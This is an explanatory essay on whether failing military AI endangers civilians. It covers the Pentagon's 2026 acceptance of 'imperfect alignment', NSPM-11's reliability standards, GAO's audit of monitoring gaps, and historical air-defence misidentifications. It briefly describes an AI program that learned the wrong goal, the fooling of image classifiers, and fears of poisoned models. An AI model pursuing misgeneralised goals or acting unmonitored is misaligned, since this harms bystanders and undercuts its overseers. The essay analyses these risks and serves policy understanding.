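# Does failing military AI endanger the general population, and can that risk justify restricting its use?

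## Who can be harmed when military AI fails

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to schedule aircraft maintenance, translate intercepted speech, recommend targets and guide weapons in the last stretch of flight. Most recent systems use machine learning, which means that engineers train them on large numbers of examples until their outputs are good enough to use, instead of writing out the rules they follow. This method has made AI far more capable but harder to check. CNAS's *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from a national security research institute in Washington, points out that engineers can trace the logic of conventional software, but nobody can reliably predict how a large trained model will react across varied situations.

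A *failure mode* is a recurring way in which a system goes wrong, such as misidentifying an object or acting outside its instructions. *Misbehaviour* is any action by an AI system that its operators did not intend, whether the cause is error, manipulation by an adversary or goals that differ from the operators'. *Alignment* is the degree to which a system does what its developers and operators intend. CNAS illustrates poor alignment with a program that researchers trained to reach a coin in an obstacle course. Because the coin was always at the right-hand end, the program learned to go right, and it still went to the right-hand edge after the researchers moved the coin. Getting better at completing the course would not have fixed this. Similarly, a targeting system that has learned to look for the wrong things becomes more dangerous as it gets better at finding them.

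People in the United States openly disagree about how much failure an army should tolerate from military AI. In January 2026, the Pentagon decided to accept "imperfect alignment" for the sake of speed. One argument for fast adoption is that failures are tolerable because they mainly harm the enemy. Critics answer that failures also harm the army's own troops, civilians near the fighting and the public at home, partly because soldiers and civilians now use some of the same AI models and tools.

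### Weapons that select targets and software that recommends them

In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue that a criticism of one kind of military AI often does not apply to another. The difference between autonomous weapons and decision-support systems matters most for who can be harmed.

An *autonomous weapon*, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. An old example is the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun on warships. If more missiles approach than the crew can handle, an operator switches on an algorithm that lets the gun pick and shoot at them by itself. Michael Horowitz, a professor who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote its directive on autonomous weapons, said in March 2026 that about 40 armed forces have fielded them since the early 1980s (*Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, interview with Jordan Schneider). Many of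 these weapons follow fixed rules. Some newer ones carry an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories, and can search an area for a particular type of tank.

A *decision-support system* is software that recommends targets or actions to a person who makes the formal decision. The Maven Smart System brings classified and public information together on a commander's screen and may suggest courses of action. Its safety depends on how well the commander checks those suggestions, but people often accept a machine's output without enough checking, a tendency called *automation bias*. Schneider gave an everyday example of how checking declines, from his own use of Claude Code, a programming assistant made by Anthropic. The assistant kept asking his permission for each step, he kept granting it, and he eventually looked up the setting that stops the questions. Nothing went wrong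 for him, but an officer who approved target recommendations the same way would still formally count as the human decision-maker.

Wood and colleagues think the main problem with a weapon that takes over only for the final approach is whether it will reliably hit the target its operators intended. They worry that software that recommends targets lets people hand over the choice of who might live or die while formally keeping it. Horowitz, too, worries less about a rogue drone swarm than about senior leaders who know little about AI and trust such tools too much.

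### The people within reach

A failure can harm enemy fighters, the user's own forces, civilians in the war zone, people in third countries and the public at home. Harm to one's own side is well documented. According to CNAS, American Patriot air-defence systems shot down a British and an American aircraft in 2003, killing three allied service members. *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology* (Sullivan, 2026) cites military researchers who traced about half of all civilian harm incidents between 2007 and 2012 to misidentification. That figure predates today's AI targeting tools, so it reflects errors made without them and is not evidence that machines do worse. People in third countries can be harmed when hostile code spreads beyond its target network or when a clash between two powers widens. The public at home can be harmed when a government uses military tools domestically or when a model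 that civilians also use has a fault.

*Spillover* is harm that a military system does to anyone other than the enemy forces its users aimed it at. The *general population* here means everyone who takes no part in the fighting, wherever they live.

Some people in the debate have a narrower group in mind. One limit that Anthropic sought in its 2026 dispute with the Pentagon was on mass surveillance of U.S. citizens, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. That limit protects only the public at home. *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026), a personal opinion post on the blog Windows on Theory, ranks harm to democracy among the most important risks of AI. This too is a danger mainly to citizens of the state that uses the system. By contrast, the technologist Peter Eckersley (2018) wrote of "civilian populations" in *The Cautious Path to Strategic Advantage* without saying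 whose.

Part of the disagreement is therefore about what "the general population" means. Suppose that an AI system recommends a strike and the bomb hits the wrong house abroad. Someone who takes the term to mean the public at home can say that the general population was never in danger. Someone who includes foreign civilians will say that it plainly was, though the two may agree on every fact about the strike. Agreeing on a definition would resolve that dispute, but not how heavily foreign civilians should weigh in the decision. Sullivan, who teaches law at the U.S. Military Academy, sees a double standard here. He observes that governments run risks with AI on the battlefield, yet none seems eager to let comparable systems distribute civil benefits to its own citizens.

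### The argument for tolerating failures

Set out in steps, the case runs as follows.

1. When military AI fails, the harm falls mainly on the enemy.
2. Harm to the enemy is acceptable in war.
3. Delay in using AI costs lives on one's own side.
4. So failures should not hold up the use of military AI.

Few people, if any, seem to assert the opening premise outright. The list is a reconstruction of a view that some arguments for speed imply, and it would be unfair to attribute all of it to any one official.

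Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, has come closest to arguing that failures would not harm bystanders, but only for a single case. He described a Chinese hypersonic missile that leaves the United States 90 seconds to respond. SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* quotes him as saying that an autonomous counterattack would be low risk "because it's in space". That reasoning depends on there being no bystanders, so it does not apply to a city. Michael also said that the military is working out different levels of autonomy for different levels of risk, which would be pointless if failures always harmed only the enemy.

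A related attitude appears in a remark by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. He told Zeta Alpha in 2023 that a weapon that works 50 to 60 per cent of the time counts as pretty good, while a self-driving car has to be almost perfect. Russell was explaining why such weapons are easy to build, not excusing their errors. But his comparison leaves out what happens in the other 40 or 50 per cent of cases, when a drone could fall into a field and waste only money, or hit the wrong house and kill the people in it.

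The better-developed defences of military AI start from nearly the opposite premise, that armed forces will not tolerate failure because it would kill their own people. Horowitz says that nobody wants weapons to work more than militaries do, since the lives of commanders and operators depend on them. Kyle Bogosian, a former member of an artillery unit, argues in *Nothing Wrong With AI Weapons* that an army is unlikely to want machines that make serious errors much more often than soldiers do. This argument is stronger because it predicts that failures will be rare and does not depend on where they occur. But the incentive protects civilians only from faults that also endanger troops. Horowitz gives the example of radar-guided missiles, already in use, which home in on enemy radars. If a radar stands on the roof of a school, a missile that hits it has worked perfectly from the army's point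 of view.

Officials assert that delaying military AI is dangerous. Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, said that Anthropic's limits risked "potentially putting our warfighters at risk", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) reports Michael's view that the department has long used too little AI and must now integrate it rapidly. Earlier, the U.S. National Security Commission on AI called facing AI-equipped adversaries without AI "an invitation to disaster". An essay in Just Security quotes that line and objects that the industry has shown little hard evidence of AI's military advantage.

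Russian jamming often cuts the radio link between Ukrainian pilots and their drones, but a drone that can fly the last kilometre by itself still reaches its target. Horowitz adds that civilian casualties have generally been less likely with guided weapons than with the area bombing of the Second World War. If AI makes weapons more accurate still, delaying its use could lead to more deaths among civilians as well as soldiers.

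Even if all three premises are true, they don't establish the conclusion. "Mainly" allows for some harm to other people, and the argument works only if that harm is smaller than the harm from delay, which the premises don't show.

### The reply and its routes

Eckersley's white paper is an early statement of the opposing worry. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, published it in August 2018. Two months earlier Google, under pressure from its employees, had announced that it would stop supplying AI services to the U.S. military's drone programme when its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon AI project, ended. Eckersley wrote for a military readership and named four dangers: opponents can fool machine-learning systems, hackers can take control of them, systems that learn by trial and error behave unpredictably, and automated forces may start or widen a war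 by accident. He considered the last danger the greatest.

He advised keeping machine learning out of target selection, fire control and most command and intelligence work in the near future, and using it for logistics, repairs and defensive cybersecurity. He also warned against decision-support systems whose recommendations would in effect shape commanders' choices. His evidence came largely from laboratory demonstrations and civilian accidents, and it did not cover the general-purpose language models that armies and civilians now share.

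Critics today can put the reply in the same form as the argument that it answers.

1. Failures of military AI also harm the user's own forces and people who take no part in the fighting.
2. Harm to those people needs a justification that harm to enemy fighters does not.
3. A gain in speed does not always supply that justification.
4. So the risk of failure can justify a restriction on some uses.

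A *restriction* is any binding limit on military use of AI, from a required test or human approval to a ban. Which uses deserve one depends on how the harm reaches people. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) lists misclassified targets, escalation caused by unpredictable outputs, and military use of civilian models. Harm can also come through shared tools and domestic use.

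Misidentification is the most direct way that failing military AI can harm people. An image classifier can recognise only the kinds of things its developers trained it on, and it typically gives no warning when it meets something new. An opponent can exploit this weakness. Eckersley cites a model turtle whose markings led computer vision systems to label it a rifle. Wood and colleagues raise a similar doubt about a South Korean anti-tank missile, whose maker advertises training on more than 800,000 images. They calculate that this many images would make less than ten hours of film. The comparison is rough, because neighbouring frames of a film are nearly identical and well-chosen stills are not, but it shows that a large number of training images is weak evidence of reliability.

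A failure that harms only the enemy can still lead to escalation. If one state's automated defences fire on another's aircraft by mistake, the other side's systems may return fire before any commander understands what happened. A commenter on Bogosian's essay compared this with the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms helped to push the American stock market down by about 10 per cent within minutes. The market recovered within the hour, but Eckersley warned that a cascade of weapons fire may allow no recovery. Bogosian replied that a runaway war would require automating command up to the level of a whole theatre, which he did not expect soon. This argument is weaker if human leaders choose to escalate a smaller clash.

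A *shared model* is an AI model, or a common base model, that serves both military and civilian users. The Belfer Center (2025) explains that companies build models such as Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT for general purposes, and users can then customise them, including for military work. One way is *fine-tuning*, or further training on a smaller set of examples to change a model's behaviour. Tech Policy Press relays press reports that the U.S. military combined Claude with Maven for planning in its 2026 campaign in Iran. CNAS warns that if one model dominates national security work, a flaw in it becomes a single point of failure. Fortune (2026) reported a similar fear at the Pentagon, where Michael worried that a rogue developer might "poison the model". A shared flaw alone is not spillover, because it may harm civilians whether or not any army uses the model. Military use adds to their risk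 only if something passes back to them, such as a change that the developer made for the army and then left in the civilian version.

*Shared tooling* is software, data, code or equipment that passes between military and civilian use. A weakness in shared code can expose many systems at once. Eckersley noted that an attacker who seizes one drone may be able to seize every drone that runs the same software. He used two civilian cases to show how far such harm can spread. In the late 1980s, a graduate student's self-copying program disabled a large fraction of the computers on the internet. In 2016, the Mirai malware took over home routers and video cameras and used them to knock out services such as PayPal and the BBC for about two hours at a time. Neither case involved AI or a military weapon, so they show only that code can affect people who have no part in a conflict.

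A government can use a surveillance system or a counter-drone weapon where its own citizens live, so distance no longer protects them as it does in a foreign war. Horowitz defends much of the autonomy in existing weapons but calls the worry about AI-enabled mass surveillance legitimate, though he expects the danger to come more from other agencies than from the Pentagon. Some of this harm comes from error, as when a system flags the wrong person, but better alignment would not prevent the harm from systems that do exactly what their operators intend.

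## The Pentagon's 2026 decision to accept "imperfect alignment"

On 9 January 2026, U.S. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent the Pentagon's senior leaders a six-page AI strategy. He directs the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, to become an "AI-first" force. He writes that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026).

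Hegseth does not explain what he means by imperfect alignment, what harms it could cause, or how large he thinks the risks of misalignment and delay are. The memorandum uses the word "civilian" only once, to refer to the department's own staff, though its classified annexes may discuss harm to civilians. He does not claim that failures would harm only the enemy, which makes his position stronger than the argument that starts from harm to the enemy, because delay could be the greater danger even if some failures kill bystanders. But his position depends entirely on comparing the two risks, and he tells his subordinates to accept the result without showing them how he reached it.

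He was slightly more specific about the danger of delay in a speech at SpaceX the same month. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, a public-radio story, he weighed "the risks to U.S. national security of moving too slowly" against "the impacts of imperfect alignment". In the quoted remarks, he still did not say who would suffer those impacts.

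### New models in 30 days, and a board to waive the rules

Hegseth wants the armed forces to be able to use the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. He instructs the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer to arrange this with the companies, and he makes it a primary criterion for buying models. The aim is reasonable, since a developer may have fixed an older model's faults in a newer one.

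Whether 30 days is enough time for testing depends on the use. Staff can find out within a month whether a model drafts letters competently, but rare errors in target recommendations are much harder to find. To be 95 per cent confident that a model makes a serious error in fewer than one case in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 representative cases in a row without a serious error. A computer can run that many in an afternoon, but people must first collect cases that resemble the battlefield and establish the right answer to each. Testers who prepare such a set in advance can reuse it for each new release.

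The memorandum also creates a "Barrier Removal Board", which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. Hegseth's list of "blockers" includes test and evaluation, certification, and the security approval that software needs before it can run on a military network. Lopez's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, the department's own account of the speech, reports him as saying that barriers in these areas "are now treated as operational risks". Some waivers would be harmless, such as letting one military office accept another's approval of a program instead of repeating the work. But Hegseth does not require the board to publish its waivers or to consider harm to outsiders before granting them.

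The board cannot waive an act of Congress, including any AI provisions Congress enacted from the 2026 defence bill. Annett and Giordano note that the armed services committees of both houses wrote such provisions into their versions of the bill, including instructions to develop governance frameworks and set up teams to assess models. The Pentagon's six "responsible AI" tenets are not protected from waiver in this way, because they come from a deputy secretary's 2021 memorandum. They call for oversight, verification and real-time monitoring, among other things.

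Emil Michael, who defends fast adoption, now oversees both the board and the office that promotes those tenets. Hegseth assigned the board to Michael's post, under secretary for research and engineering. The chief digital and AI officer, who is responsible for the tenets, used to report directly to the deputy secretary. In August 2025 the department moved that officer under Michael's post too, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a review published on 14 October 2026 by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Michael may balance the two duties well, but a dispute over speed and testing no longer has to go to anyone above him.

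The most visible part of the strategy is GenAI.mil, a website meant to give all three million of the department's civilian and military staff access to leading commercial models at every level of classification. It opened in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini. *Pentagon boasts of using AI to write reports mandated by Congress* (2026) reports the Pentagon technology chief's claim that users had grown from 80,000 that month to 1.5 million in June 2026. Service members have used generative AI to write personnel evaluations and award citations, where the worst an error is likely to do is hurt a colleague.

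Another project in the same memorandum, Agent Network, is for AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Hegseth wants them to support work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", where the kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. His sentence on imperfect alignment covers both the award citation and the strike, but an argument that justifies carelessness with the citation does very little to justify it with the strike.

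### What speaks for moving fast

Michael said "Speed defines victory in the AI era", according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. The argument is that strength in war is relative. An army whose software takes an hour to find a missile launcher can lose to one whose software takes a minute, however carefully the first army tested its software. GAO wants more checks on military AI, but it shares the worry about rivals, writing that adversaries are investing heavily in AI in ways that threaten global security.

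In June 2026, Donald Trump added a moral point in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), asserting that America's competitors use military AI with little regard for human oversight or civil liberties. If he is right, civilians could also be harmed when the more careful side falls behind. That is a better reason to hurry than national advantage alone, but it holds only while the United States remains more careful than its competitors.

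The argument for speed is weakest where a delay gives the enemy nothing to exploit. An adversary gains little if the military takes another month to automate award citations. Fielding a targeting system early is no advantage if the enemy can fool it. Hegseth writes that the United States has a lead to build on, which suggests that it has some time for testing, though he would answer that a lead disappears if nobody defends it.

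Critics also dispute that checks slow adoption. According to GAO's summary, the Pentagon said in its 2022 plan for responsible AI that trustworthy systems spread faster because people hesitate less to use them. Both sides are probably right about different stages of adoption. Skipping a test gets the software to a unit sooner, but the unit may not use software it distrusts.

People make terrible mistakes in war without AI, such as the misidentifications that Sullivan cites. An army that refuses software until it is flawless therefore keeps relying on human judgement that it knows can kill the wrong people. Bogosian compares machines with soldiers on this kind of error, and Trump's memorandum claims that AI can enable precise operations that minimise harm to civilians. Of all the arguments for haste, this one most directly addresses the worry about the general population, because it concerns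 their safety.

To use it, though, one has to know how often people and machines err under the same conditions, and neither Hegseth nor Trump gives a figure. One also has to know how many more decisions the machine makes possible. Suppose that officers working without software choose 100 targets a month and get 10 wrong. If software halves their error rate but lets them choose 1,000 targets a month, they get 50 wrong. A model's errors can also spread further than a tired analyst's misreading of one photograph, because the same fault can recur in every unit that uses the model until somebody notices.

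**Learning in the field.** Hegseth wants projects in which "failure accelerates learning and improvement", with feedback from operators "within days not years". This makes sense because no test range reproduces everything an enemy will try, and engineers who wait for a perfect test may learn later. The method should work well on GenAI.mil, where a clerk who sees a wrong date in a draft can correct and report it.

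Engineers may never learn that a strike was wrong. The crew sees a building collapse and records a hit, and the people who could say that it was a home have no way to reach the software's developers. By the time an error is discovered, someone outside the army has already been harmed in an experiment they never agreed to join. The 30-day target adds another problem, because what operators learn about one model may not apply to its replacement. Field experience is most useful when users can see a system's mistakes and the system stays in service long enough for anyone to apply what was learned.

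### Whether commanders will reject bad tools

Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, and Bogosian both expect armies to reject unreliable AI out of self-interest. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who favors caution, makes a similar point. "Responsible AI should be considered the same as operationally effective AI", he says in Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). He means that good testing helps soldiers as well as bystanders, because it shows soldiers what a system can and cannot do.

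He is right about many faults. A missile that goes astray wastes ammunition and leaves the enemy able to shoot back, so a commander has good reason to get rid of such weapons, which also makes the civilians they might have hit safer.

But suppose the software correctly finds an enemy officer and badly underestimates how many neighbours are at home. The strike succeeds, and the neighbours' deaths are a problem for the commander only if someone counts them and makes him answer for them, or if he cares about them anyway. Many commanders do care, and armies also have reasons to avoid killing civilians, such as keeping allies and the cooperation of local people. But these reasons vary from war to war, and they are weakest when the victims are far away or nobody can trace the harm to its cause. A commander may never hear of a computer failure in a third country that began with his own side's code.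 Self-interest therefore protects outsiders from a fault only to the extent that harm to them is also a problem for the commander.

The January memorandum adds incentives, some of which favour tools that people use over tools that they have checked. Hegseth has the chief digital and AI officer rank projects by speed and impact. He wants staff usage figures to help decide which systems keep their funding, and he threatens the budgets of exercises that do not make meaningful use of AI. Usage figures can support safety when soldiers are free to abandon a bad tool, because its usage will fall. But soldiers may not have that freedom if their superiors need high usage to protect a budget.

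A commander also has to know that a tool is bad. Daniels argues that soldiers must learn a system's limits so that they recognise when not to leave a decision to it. This can be hard with bought software, as one answer that GAO collected suggests. According to Bot Mutiny's blog post on the GAO review, *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), an Air Force response included a complaint that companies' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics.

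### The standard that Trump set in June

Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) on 5 June 2026, replacing a memorandum from the Biden administration. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift in priority from governance to speed of adoption. That is a fair description of the tone, but NSPM-11 also contains a safety standard that Hegseth's strategy lacks. Trump requires national security agencies to ensure that every AI technology they adopt is designed to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and he defines each word.

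- *Reliability* is the ability to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions.
- *Robustness* is the ability to keep up a level of performance in varied circumstances, including some outside the intended operating conditions.
- *Steerability* is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues a given set of objectives.
- *Controllability* is the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and to take corrective action.

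Steerability is close to alignment, and the four together would rule out many systems. They would exclude an image classifier that works in the desert but fails in snow, because it is not robust, and an agent whose operators cannot see what it is doing, because it is not controllable. Trump also calls for rigorous testing, evaluation, validation and verification, the kind of work Hegseth had listed as a blocker five months earlier.

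The two documents do not flatly contradict each other, since engineers can design a system to be steerable and still fall short. Trump gives no number for how far short a system may fall, which is what matters for anyone in its path. He defines robustness as keeping "a level of performance" without saying which level. He left the test methods to the secretary of war, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, and to the director of national intelligence, who had 120 days, until early October 2026, to submit standard methods for White House review. The four words would have force only if those methods are strict, because almost any system could pass a loose test.

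Trump orders the secretary of war to bring the department's policies, including its directive on autonomous weapons, into line with NSPM-11. In principle, the memorandum's call for rigorous testing therefore outranks the January strategy. But Trump also tells agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and to provide the most advanced models "without delay". Officials can therefore cite the memorandum to justify either shortening a test or keeping it as it is.

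Trump writes that commanders, directors and heads of agencies "shall remain responsible and accountable" for seeing that "these obligations are met at every level of command". Under those obligations, agencies must not use AI to censor speech, build in ideological bias or carry out unlawful surveillance, and they must respect Americans' civil liberties and privacy. The passage protects the public at home, mainly from abuse rather than error, and does not mention foreign civilians or deaths caused by faulty systems. Commanders may still be accountable for those under other law, but this passage does not add to their duty.

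The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group, doubts even that protection. Its *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy. NSPM-11 does require commanders to obey the law, so the accusation is about enforcement. The text gives EPIC some support on that point, since its closing provisions state that the memorandum creates no right that anyone could enforce in court against the government.

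### What ten projects told the auditors

The GAO review offers a rare view of how Pentagon teams handle these risks. The auditors surveyed ten parts of the department, including the Army, the Navy and Cyber Command, about one AI project each. The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) dates the survey to between 12 June and 14 August 2025. The answers predate Hegseth's memorandum by about five months, so they cannot show its effects.

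Six of the ten officials reported that their teams had identified risks in using the project in an operational environment, and four reported that theirs had not. Target recognition always carries some risk, so a team that found none may not have looked very hard. The answers therefore don't show which projects are dangerous and which are safe.

Four officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the responsible-AI tenets. EconoTimes words this more strongly than KJZZ, reporting that none of the requirements in those four cases matched the tenets. Both versions describe only the projects' requirements. A system could be safe even if nobody wrote the tenets into its requirements, and some of the projects were at an early stage. But engineers tend to build and test what the requirements specify, so a safeguard missing from them may never get built.

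Seven officials expected someone to continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, but the other three did not know whether anyone would. This is the most troubling answer for Hegseth's strategy, because the Pentagon can learn from failures in the field only if someone is watching for them. The three officials' colleagues may have had a plan, but people who help build a military AI system ought to know whether it will be monitored.

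Ten answers are too few to show how common any of this is. The department had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026, and officials thought the true number was higher, so the survey covered less than 3 per cent of them. GAO did not choose the ten at random, and it warns against generalising from them. Even in a random sample of ten, three "don't know" answers would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. The officials were also describing their own projects, and the survey did not measure how often any system fails or whether a failure has hurt anyone.

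The answers show that such gaps exist in at least a few projects run by major parts of the American military. They are also evidence that the tenets do not yet govern all of the Pentagon's AI work. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR why some teams might feel free to skip them: "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day". However, most of the teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, and nine of the ten components had set up oversight bodies or begun to.

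In 2023 the Pentagon authorised ten positions for its Responsible AI Division, including an AI ethicist. By February 2026 it had filled three, and officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the rest while the office was restructuring. By April 2026 the department had not finished 29 of the 64 tasks in its 2022 plan, Military Times reports. A working council meant to help the services solve such problems together did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. Officials from four components said they had difficulties in those months that more collaboration could have eased.

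The lapse in meetings began more than a year before Hegseth signed his memorandum, so the memorandum did not cause it. He inherited a weak system of checks and then told the department to go faster. In September 2026 three Democratic senators, Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons, wrote of their "growing concern" that agencies had put adopting AI ahead of governing it. GAO recommended that the Pentagon give the council a charter and address the division's staffing needs. The department agreed to both, but a GAO representative told NPR that it had done neither by 22 October.

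## Air-defence and missile-warning systems that misidentified what they saw

Air defence has a longer record of whom failing systems hurt, which GAO's survey of ten Pentagon projects did not measure. Armed forces have used computers to help sort radar contacts into friends and enemies for more than 40 years, and official inquiries into some of the worst mistakes have published what went wrong. The older systems were not AI in the modern sense, because engineers wrote their rules by hand. But like users of AI, their crews had to decide whether to trust the computer's output when they had little time to check it.

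An air-defence system that mistakes a harmless aircraft for an attacker may kill people who are not enemies. If the system misses a real attacker, the missile or bomber gets through to the people the system was supposed to protect. Neither mistake harms the enemy, so the premise that failures mainly harm the enemy is almost by definition wrong for this kind of weapon. The premise is more plausible for a weapon that targets tanks in an empty desert, where a malfunction will probably make it hit sand or another enemy vehicle.

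### Two Patriot shootdowns in 2003

The Patriot is an American system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode an operator must authorise each shot, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. John Hawley, a psychologist who worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, traces the automatic mode in *Patriot Wars* (2017) to Safeguard, a 1970s system meant to stop nuclear warheads at the edge of space. He thinks this mode never suited the crowded air lower down. The Army at first told crews not to use automatic mode, but came to rely on it after crews used it against Iraqi missiles in the 1991 Gulf War.

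On the night of 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the plane was beginning its descent at about 18,000 feet when it appeared on the display of a Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles. The display showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. Their equipment sent a coded query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, a method called identification friend or foe (IFF), but received no answer. The crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen instantly.

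The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry found many contributing faults. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered the many types available worldwide instead of the ones Iraq was likely to have, so a descending Tornado matched them. The Tornado's encrypted IFF had failed without its crew knowing, most likely because it lost power. A simpler code, which all coalition aircraft used, might have identified the plane, but nobody had loaded it into the battery's equipment. The battery's communications gear was still on its way from the United States, so the battery's crew lacked a full picture of the surrounding air traffic. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the plane as its path changed, but the Army had trained them to fire early and to trust the system.

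U.S. Central Command, which ran the war, found no negligence. The crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and followed the rules, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). That makes the case more worrying, because following the rules more strictly would not have saved the airmen. To prevent the shot, someone had to notice before the war that the rules and the software together allowed it.

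Commanders then tried to add a check by leaving batteries in automatic mode but putting the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody switched a launcher back to ready. In early April, radar interference produced a false ballistic-missile track. The officer directing the battalion's fire ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley believes the officer only wanted to prepare, and had forgotten or never known that a ready launcher in automatic mode would fire by itself. One launcher fired a missile, whose onboard seeker searched for a ballistic missile but found a U.S. Navy F/A-18 instead. The missile hit the plane and killed the pilot.

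The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives a different account, reporting Central Command's conclusion that operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the F/A-18 itself for an Iraqi missile. On either account, several people accepted the same error. Agreement between three posts is weak evidence that an identification is correct if all three rely on related radar data.

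Patriot units also engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon. Eight of the engagements succeeded and the ninth probably did, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. Patriot may well have saved more people than the three it killed, though nobody knows how many those missiles would have killed.

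The panel's figures also show how a system can be very accurate and still be dangerous to trust. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in those 30 days, so the two losses were about one in 20,000 flights. But the system made 11 engagements, nine correct and two wrong, so nearly one in five destroyed a friendly aircraft. When real attackers are rare, even a small error rate can make a large share of the alarms false.

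The response to the second loss shows that a restriction can weaken defences. According to Hawley, the Air Force stopped Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for units to wait for permission, so the rule in effect took Patriot out of the war. The coalition was lucky that there were no more ballistic missiles to shoot down.

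### Two airliners

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The ship carried Aegis, a computerised system that tracks aircraft and guides missiles. Seven minutes after take-off, Vincennes shot the airliner down, killing all 290 people on board, including 66 children.

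Aegis had tracked the airliner correctly. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the U.S. Navy's inquiry, found from the recorded data that the airliner had been climbing and sending a civilian code. Crew members nevertheless reported that it was descending towards them and had sent a code they associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The captain decided to fire less than four minutes after first hearing of a possible threat. Fogarty attributed the mistake to stress and to "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an attack fit the evidence to that expectation.

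The equipment made the human error easier to make. An operator had apparently left the IFF receiver set to the airport's position, where it could pick up a military aircraft on the ground. The large screens did not show altitude, so crew members had to compare successive readings on a small display to tell whether the plane was climbing or descending. But the main fault was human, and the case partly supports automation, because software that compared two altitude readings would have shown that the plane was climbing.

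Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 left Tehran on 8 January 2020, a few hours after Iran had fired missiles at bases housing American troops in Iraq. Iranian forces expected retaliation, and a Revolutionary Guards unit fired two missiles at the Boeing 737 from a Tor, a Russian-made short-range air-defence system, killing all 176 people on board. Many of the dead were Iranian citizens, and most of the passengers were on their way to Canada.

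Iran's civil aviation authority blamed a series of human errors in its 2021 final report. On this account, the radar correctly located the plane relative to itself, but the crew had moved the launcher and failed to realign it with north, so the display gave the plane's direction wrongly by about 105 degrees. The airliner, which had just left Tehran's main airport, therefore looked like a target approaching the capital. The operator tried to report it, but the message did not get through, and he fired without the required permission.

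A forensic team appointed by the Canadian government found no evidence that anyone had planned the shootdown, but complained that Iran had offered little evidence for its account. It also blamed Iranian authorities for leaving the airspace open to civilian flights. Closing it would have protected the passengers even if the launcher was misaligned and the operator broke the rules.

Flight 752 is also relevant to the dispute over who counts as the general population. Even if the term covers only a country's own public, it includes the Iranians killed by Iran's own air defence.

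### Incidents since 2024

Aegis was again in use on 22 December 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea. The Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, had been firing drones and missiles at the ship's group, and the crew mistook the returning jet for an anti-ship missile. Both aviators ejected and survived. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, a second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind another F/A-18.

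U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) summarises the inquiry, which faulted the cruiser crew's poor training together and their failure to correct one another forcefully. TWZ adds that the ship's IFF had failed repeatedly and that the people on duty did not know it was down. Investigators still held the captain responsible for a decision that was wrong given the information he had. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that after someone in the air radioed "Stop shooting at us", almost five minutes passed before the battle watch captain gave an order to hold fire.

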